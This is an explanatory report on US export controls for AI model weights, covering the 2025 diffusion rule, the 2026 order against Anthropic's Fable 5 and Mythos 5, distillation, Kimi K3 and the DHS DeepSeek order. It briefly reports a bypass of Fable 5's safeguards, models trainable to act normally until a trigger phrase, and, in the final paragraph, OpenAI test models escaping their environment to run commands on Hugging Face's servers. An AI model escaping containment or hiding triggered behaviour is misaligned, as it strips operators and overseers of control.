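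### What classification 4E091 covered

The rule created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. It did not control models trained with less, since their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

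An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take almost four months at full speed to reach the threshold. Chips in real training runs work well below full speed. Even if its chips had run at full speed, DeepSeek's training run for V3 would have reached only about a tenth of the threshold.

For most countries, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. It reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do, and would probably lead to more diversions because ordinary computers can copy weights. If they met security conditions, companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could receive weights without a licence and keep them almost anywhere except China and other arms-embargoed countries. The control also covered weights made abroad with controlled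 chips, so a developer in Dubai that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send its weights to another country.

BIS put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Vietnam could still send questions to an American model. The rule was meant to spread the benefits of these models without transferring their weights.

### Why open weights were exempt

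Developers who published their weights needed no licence. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in openness, such as letting small research groups study the models' safety and helping small companies build some of the best translation tools. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, and it let users do a moderate amount of further training on published models without a licence.

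Under the exemption, a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Vietnam but not to publish them for anyone to download. This is partly because American export rules have long exempted published information. BIS may also have expected companies that spend heavily on a leading model to keep its weights private, which would make the exemption matter less.

The rule also exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best open one, because a thief would download the open model instead. This is sensible, but it let developers outside BIS's control reduce the number of models the rule covered. If a Chinese developer published a model better than an American company's second-best closed model, the American company would no longer need a licence for that model. Controls on closed weights are therefore useful only for models that are better than the best open one,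 and BIS had no way to keep closed models ahead.

### Off the books without a test

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS's head also told enforcement officers not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster attributes the retreat partly to protests from industry and allies. Most of the industry's complaints were about chips, as was most of the rule.

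Classification 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed it in November 2026. During that time, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. Because the control was never enforced, there is no evidence of how many licences companies would have sought or whether the security conditions would have prevented theft.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5 only to a limited group. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real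 time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

*Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Enterprise AI World) reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The letter isn't public, and people disagree about what happened. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other companies' models could do the same things. A security researcher who had seen the Amazon researchers' work called it defensive. A single-source report suggested another motive, that a China-linked group had used Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government never raised this concern.

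On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and gave the government more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the new safeguards would block more harmless requests during routine coding.

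### The case against the order

Security experts argued in an open letter that the order hurt developers and security teams, who use the best models to find flaws in their software. Without those models, attackers with nearly as capable ones could find the same flaws first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that summarizes the letter, also objected that Washington had singled out one company, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. At first, other developers with similar models faced only voluntary government testing before release, but Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) wrote on 1 July in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the government had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

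Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order would drive foreign customers to open models. They point out that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai must have trained that model long before the order, so the order influenced at most the timing and marketing of the release. But a business in Singapore that lost a service overnight would have good reason to want a copy that nobody can switch off.

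Their point about staff is stronger. They report that up to 70 percent of technical employees at leading American developers were born abroad, and an order covering all foreign nationals would bar many of them from their own work. The share barred would be lower than 70 percent, because many of those employees are now American citizens. The January 2025 rule avoided this problem by exempting foreign staff of American and allied companies.

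Hoefer separates two tests for controlling a model. A government can ask whether the model gives an adversary something it couldn't get elsewhere, or whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence fits the first test, and so did the 2025 rule, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The second test is easier to apply and covers far more models. Its supporters can fairly say that by the time officials have proved a model is uniquely dangerous, it may be too late to contain it. But in June nobody outside the government knew which test officials were using. An American testing centre already examines leading models before release, and the government could publish which results would lead to which restrictions.

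### Controlling a service and controlling a file

The order showed how much power a government has over a hosted model. Anthropic could cut off every customer in the world within hours, and restore access just as easily, because every request went through servers it controlled or rented. Users kept only the answers they had received during the three days the model was available. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

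The order was much less effective at separating foreigners from Americans. A crypto exchange that holds copies of its customers' passports can block one nationality and keep serving the rest. Binance took about nine months to extend identity checks from new customers to existing ones, while Anthropic had a few hours to comply. Anthropic's ban on companies with majority Chinese ownership didn't help, because a company's ownership doesn't reveal the nationality of the employee using the model.

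A government that wants the option of excluding some users must therefore require identity checks before an emergency. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells AI companies to consider whether they need such checks. Requiring a passport for low-risk uses, such as help with an essay, would be excessive, and some people would borrow an account anyway. Developers could limit the checks to the few models or features that worry officials most.

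Export law was written for someone sending a particular thing to a particular person, so it fits a hosted model poorly. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the computation or the ability. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some of a model's answers are controlled information, and that the company hosting the model is probably the exporter. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions about several kinds of weapon. Every model produced information that probably needed a licence in at least one category, though the testers didn't check the answers by building anything.

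On this view a host could be liable even when a user tricks the model, because civil penalties for export violations don't require intent. Banks face similar liability under sanctions law, but they can check a name against a list in a fraction of a second, while an expert can take hours to decide whether a technical answer needs a licence. Strict enforcement would lead hosts to refuse questions about large areas of ordinary engineering. Just Security's proposal to focus on the most sensitive technologies is more workable, since hosts could then build filters for a short list of subjects.

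### Whether weights are speech

No court has decided whether the American government may stop someone from publishing model weights. The nearest cases come from the 1990s, when the government controlled the export of encryption software. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Bernstein sued and won. An appeals panel agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because cryptographers use it to express ideas the way mathematicians use equations.

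The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before it could do so, so the ruling has no legal force. Other courts followed its reasoning. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that encryption source code was protected speech. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) held that a program that unlocked DVDs was also protected speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

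EFF, which represented Bernstein, sees export controls on AI models as a repeat of the encryption dispute. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the government that courts might find that controls on publishing weights violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees because weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and their main purpose is to make a computer do something. In an example Rozenshtein borrows from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, handing somebody a padlock is a good way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein also distinguishes weights from scientific data, such as seismograph readings, because people mostly use weights to run the model.

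That answer is probably right about most downloads, but it understates the role of research. Scientists examine weights to find out how models work, and BIS listed safety research among the benefits of publishing them. A court could accept this and still follow *Corley*, which would let the government restrict publication if it had an important reason unrelated to the ideas involved. The dispute would then be about how good the government's evidence is. The *Van Loon* ruling on Tornado Cash offers little guidance because the court decided that case on the meaning of property.

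American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing, and generally prefer to punish unlawful publication afterwards. Punishing a developer for publishing model weights may deter others, but it can't retrieve the file. Requiring permission before publication is therefore the control most likely to work, but also the hardest to defend in court.

Rozenshtein accepts that stopping people from using a model could violate their rights, much as a ban on a video game would. The June order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. By that reasoning, the order may have been easier to challenge than Washington's abandoned licence requirement for weights.

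### Theft

Weights can leak even if their developer never publishes them. Two early leaks involved people who had permission to have the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both cases support BIS's concern about trusted recipients, though neither model was among the most powerful of its time.

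Professional thieves would have more options. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribery, hacking and tampering with hardware. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 got in through an employee's computer, and a developer's staff are vulnerable to the same approach. A theft of weights would also be harder to notice than a theft of coins.

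Weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them is a good defence against theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it does this and also requires two people to approve access to its weights. A server that writes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes a second. If the developer capped the server at that speed, copying a 500-gigabyte file through it would take about 145 days. A thief who controlled 100 servers and took a different part from each would need only a day and a half, so the developer also has to monitor the total leaving all of them. The cap doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so access also needs a second person's approval.

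### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it without permission by sending a stronger model thousands of well-chosen questions, recording the answers and training its own model to reproduce them. The rival doesn't get the weights, and it still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but it saves much of the work of discovering how to train the stronger model.

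In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models. It attributed about 13 million of those messages to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused and favour tighter controls on China. The number of messages doesn't show how much the accused companies' models improved.

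If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and tokens cost $15 per million, 16 million answers would have cost about $480,000, while training a leading model costs many millions.

The 24,000 accounts sent 16 million messages, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a keen programmer could send in a few weeks. Limits on individual accounts would miss this activity, just as they would miss a large deposit split among many bank accounts. Many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to services that resell access, much as brokers do at crypto exchanges.

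Anthropic said it had built tools to recognize the patterns of such questioning, tightened identity checks on the kinds of account most often abused, and begun sharing warning signs with other developers. OpenAI hides its reasoning models' full working from users, partly because rivals could learn from it. Honest customers may therefore face more checks or see less of how a model reached its answer. Sharing warnings looks the most useful, since a network of resellers that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones at another.

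Distillers are easier to control than weight thieves because they need continued access to the model. Anthropic said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. Closing a distiller's accounts cuts it off from new answers, but it keeps the old ones and can publish any model it has already trained on them.

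## Restrict open weights after release

In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on an American model's outputs. Five days later Moonshot published K3's weights for anyone to download. A government that wants to restrict a published model can still put pressure on its developer, the sites that host the file, the cloud companies that rent out chips to run it, and the businesses that build products with it, but it can do almost nothing about a copy on somebody's own computer.

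### Kimi K3 and the charges against it

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that K3 is the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights, and that developers anywhere may use, alter and redistribute it. Even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best publicly available models of early 2026, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026).

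On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying. He said it had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, using an internal platform that switched access methods to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

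Kratsios made these accusations in a post on X, which is much weaker evidence than the court papers behind the American smuggling cases. Buying the servers would have broken American rules, but renting chips in Thailand may not have, because Washington did not restrict large rentals until November. If Kratsios meant that K3 was distilled from Fable 5, its answers could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training, because Fable 5 was open to the public for only about 18 days before K3's launch.

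Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could consider "sanctions and Entity List designations" if distillation amounted to theft. Neither had followed by mid-October. On 19 October the State Department penalized five Chinese entities for stealing trade secrets, but those entities were connected to the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, who took documents. A distiller collects answers that the developer's own servers send out, so it is harder to call distillation theft of a trade secret. In late November, Reuters's sources described pressure on Moonshot from chip restrictions and from American developers' measures against distillation.

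Bessent made his threat while only Moonshot held the weights, and the company published them anyway. Controlling weights before publication depends on which government can give the developer orders, and for K3 that was Beijing.

### What a listing would do to the developer

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what American companies can send it. It would not stop an American from downloading K3, as Stout points out, and export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can get for free. Moonshot is a Chinese company, so its suppliers already need a licence to send it the strongest chips. A listing would mainly extend that requirement to weaker chips and other American products.

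Treasury sanctions would go further. Americans could no longer pay Moonshot for its own hosted service, and foreign banks might drop the company. But people who download the weights pay nothing, so there is no payment to block. The 1977 act behind most American sanctions also exempts "informational materials", and Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Lawyers would argue over whether weights count as informational materials, as they already argue over whether weights are speech.

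Evidence from crypto suggests that a sanctions listing affects a company's continuing business. Garantex, the Russian exchange, had to hide its addresses from American exchanges every day because it still needed to deal with them. People who have downloaded K3 don't need anything more from Moonshot, so listing Moonshot could affect only its later models.

Chip controls may already be slowing those down. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new Moonshot model starts six months behind the best American one. Just before its replacement arrived, it would be 12 months behind if releases were six months apart, and 18 months behind if they were 12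 months apart. Moonshot would lose customers as a result, although they could switch to open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

A model doesn't become less dangerous when better models make it less attractive. If K3 could help someone break into a hospital's computers in July 2026, the same file can still do so in 2028, unless the hospital has fixed the flaws by then.

### Hosting sites

Most developers find open models on Hugging Face, an American site where anyone can publish a model. Chinese models made up 41 percent of its downloads over the past year, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, so an order to remove them would inconvenience many people.

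A restriction would have to come very quickly to keep the weights from spreading. If K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, downloading them would take about 31 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and 19 minutes in a data centre with a connection a hundred times faster. Even if Hugging Face removed a model on the day it appeared, complete copies would exist elsewhere. An American order also wouldn't reach ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese hosting site.

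GitHub's removal of the Tornado Cash code in 2022 had a similar weakness, because copies survived and one was soon back on GitHub. The removal still made the code harder for ordinary people to find for a little over six weeks. A hosting ban would probably make K3 harder for them to find for longer than that, if the government didn't back down.

Copies are also hard to recognize. A site can calculate a short fingerprint of a file and reject any upload that matches it. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people routinely change nearly all the weights when they compress a model to run on cheaper machines. Similarly, the exchange HTX became harder to block when it started replacing its wallet addresses.

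The site would also have to decide what to do about adapted versions. Just Security counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Removing only Qwen would leave those models in place, but removing them too would punish thousands of developers whose only connection with Alibaba is that they built on its models.

Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court, and cites the American measures against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, as a model. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and from updating copies already there. Antivirus software needs updates to recognize new viruses, so the ban also affected existing users, but an open-weight model can keep answering questions without updates.

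### The cost of running a copy

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. Developers often store each weight in 16 or 8 bits, and can usually compress it to 4 bits, or half a byte, with a modest loss of quality. Moonshot released an earlier Kimi model in 4-bit form. At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes.

The model also needs memory for the conversation it is working on, and adding a fifth for this brings the total to about 1.7 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so K3 needs 12 of them. Server makers usually put eight in a machine, so the buyer needs two machines, with 16 chips in total. At $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the largest smuggling indictment, the chips cost $496,000. At 8 bits per weight, K3 would need 24 chips, which would cost $744,000.

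Qwen3-8B, a small model that Alibaba published in 2025, has about 8 billion weights. The same calculation gives a 4-gigabyte file that needs about 5 gigabytes of memory.

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 2.8 trillion | 8 billion |
| File size at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Memory needed | About 1.7 terabytes | About 5 gigabytes |
| Hardware | 16 H200s in two servers | One graphics card for gamers |
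| Rough price | $500,000 | $300 |
| Download at 100 megabits a second | 31 hours | 5 minutes |

Many people already own a laptop that can run the small model, so no supplier has a chance to refuse them. K3's users do depend on suppliers, though less than the price suggests. A user willing to wait far longer for each answer could keep the weights in ordinary server memory, which is much cheaper per gigabyte.

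Most people who want K3 will rent the chips or pay somebody who has them. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, 16 H200s cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. Four hours would cost less than $200.

### What cloud companies could refuse

Cloud companies could stop offering K3 as a service, which would cut off users who don't know how to set it up themselves. But customers could still rent machines and load the weights onto them. Cloud companies don't normally read their customers' data, and a customer running K3 looks much like one running any other large model. Crypto exchanges can identify coins from Tornado Cash more easily, because the ledger shows where they came from.

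Every large cloud company would also have to refuse to serve K3. When most of Ethereum's block builders dropped Tornado Cash transactions, one large builder that still accepted them was enough to keep their delays short. In the same way, one willing cloud company could serve K3 to customers anywhere over the internet. Some of the most likely candidates are in China. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud unit has K3 working with a system built on its own chips, and that a platform using Huawei's Ascend 910C can also run it.

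The November 2026 US rule on rented chips barely restricts this business. Sixteen H200s, enough to run one copy of K3, have a total processing performance of about 253,000, or 2 percent of the rule's threshold. A Chinese company could run 47 copies in a Malaysian data centre without crossing that threshold. The rule will do much more to slow the training of K3's successor.

Washington could use its chip licences more directly, because data centres in Malaysia and Thailand now need one for each new purchase of advanced chips. BIS could grant licences only to operators that agree not to host a named model. Operators might accept this condition to keep their access to chips, much as foreign banks cut off Russian customers to keep their access to dollars. However, the condition would be hard to check, and it would use up American influence on a model whose weights customers could still get elsewhere.

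Developers can also pass some of a large model's abilities on to smaller ones. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also published smaller versions, which it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. These are weaker than R1, but some run on a home computer. A control that depends on K3's size therefore covers only the abilities that nobody has yet passed on to a smaller model.

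### The federal order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tried to restrict a published model by targeting the products companies build on it. On 20 October 2026 it disclosed an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order relies on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. It does not cover agencies' national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek on intelligence systems.

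DHS signed the order on 24 July, 88 days before disclosing it. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period ran from the signing, it ended on 22 September, before most companies selling software to the government could have known about the order.

The restriction is much narrower than a ban on Chinese AI. It doesn't affect private users, and because it doesn't name Moonshot, agencies can still use K3, which launched eight days earlier. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, the US Navy and New York State had already restricted DeepSeek in 2025.

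Most of the risks that DHS cites come from DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, its applications collect personal information, and Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers avoids these risks because it doesn't have to send data to the company. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses. That risk applies to local copies too, and it is hard to rule out because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase. DHS can reasonably decide that checking every installation isn't worth the effort when agencies can use other models.

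Removing products built on DeepSeek will be harder than removing DeepSeek's app. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking these products as a major challenge. Suppose a contractor sells an agency a program for summarizing letters, and the program uses a version of Meta's Llama that somebody trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The contractor may have downloaded that model under a name that mentions neither Meta nor DeepSeek. Sanctions law blocks any firm at least half owned by blocked persons, but nobody has set a comparable threshold for when a model derived partly from DeepSeek's counts as DeepSeek's.

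DHS could ask suppliers to state which models their products use and to keep records that an inspector can check. Suppliers have a reason to answer truthfully, because they can lose their contracts and be prosecuted if they lie to a federal customer. Federal agencies are also repeat customers, unlike the anonymous buyers who cause problems for chip sellers. After a model's release, a government has the most leverage as a customer, but that leverage protects only its own systems.

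Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicizing trade. On 21 October, China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The ministry described the order as if it covered Chinese AI companies in general, and asked the United States to use the two countries' AI dialogue. In July, Chinese officials and state media had described the accusations against Moonshot as part of an effort to contain China's open-weight models (Li, *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2*, 2026).

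The protests did not end the trade truce, which both governments extended in November. Beijing may object less to limits on what American agencies buy than to adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which Commerce has so far held off doing.

### A private copy and a mixer

Tornado Cash lost most of its traffic after the 2022 sanctions even though nobody could switch it off. An open-weight model can't be switched off either, and it has fewer of the weaknesses that made the sanctions effective.

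| | Tornado Cash | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | Essential, because it hides each payment among other people's | Unnecessary |
| Ordinary money | Users eventually have to sell their coins | Users want the answers themselves |
| Connection | Every deposit and withdrawal goes through Ethereum | Works offline |
| If others leave | Everyone who stays has less privacy | Existing copies work as before |
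| Record of use | A public ledger | None outside the machine that runs it |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | A laptop for small models, 16 chips for K3 |

The equipment row is the only one where the model is easier to control. If every American company stopped using K3, fewer people would write tools for it or adapt it to new tasks, which would slow its improvement. But someone misusing it in secret would still have a copy as capable as before.

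A government could still forbid people to have the weights. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics read as covering downloading DeepSeek's weights. It did not become law. To enforce such a ban against individuals, the police would have to search private computers for a file that looks like any other large block of numbers. Prosecuting people for what they do with a model, such as fraud or hacking, needs no new law and doesn't affect other users.

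### The case for restriction and the case against

Supporters of restriction argue, with good reason, that a company hosting a model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, whereas anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Making the weights harder to get after release could still help, since some people who would misuse a model that takes five minutes to set up won't spend a week finding one. The argument is weak for models that fit on a laptop and strongest for a large model with a specific dangerous ability, because a would-be misuser might have to go through a cloud company to run it.

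There is also a commercial argument. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. Ball's employer competes with the companies that publish them, but the worry is reasonable, since training a leading model is expensive and customers may not pay for something slightly better than a free one. Stout replies that customers who switch have decided the better model isn't worth its price, and that Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of much of the cloud industry without destroying investment in software.

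Bessent warns about Chinese open models partly as a trade problem, like goods sold below cost to ruin foreign competitors. Stout doubts this too, because a company that gives its models away has no obvious way to raise prices later and recover its losses. That is a good objection if Moonshot only wants profit, but a government that supports open models to make other countries depend on Chinese technology might never need to recover the money.

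Opponents say restrictions would mostly hurt people who obey them. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that an American ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage without removing any security threat, because developers everywhere else could still use Chinese models. Just Security argues that restricting American open models would push most governments, universities and start-ups to Chinese ones, since they can't afford to train a leading model and will build on whatever is open.

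The Tornado Cash record gives this argument some support, since few new users joined after the sanctions while North Korea's hackers eventually came back. It can't show how many of the users who stayed away were honest. The mechanism is easier to see for open models. A hospital or a bank would drop K3 as soon as its lawyers saw a risk, even if the law were unclear. A criminal who already had a copy could keep using it, with no lawyers to object and no supplier to cut off access.

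Defenders of computer networks are among the lawful users. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face said it had used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Zhipu (Z.ai), in its response. Hugging Face could perhaps have used an American model, but a security team under attack has good reason to prefer a model that it can run on its own machines and that no outside company can switch off.
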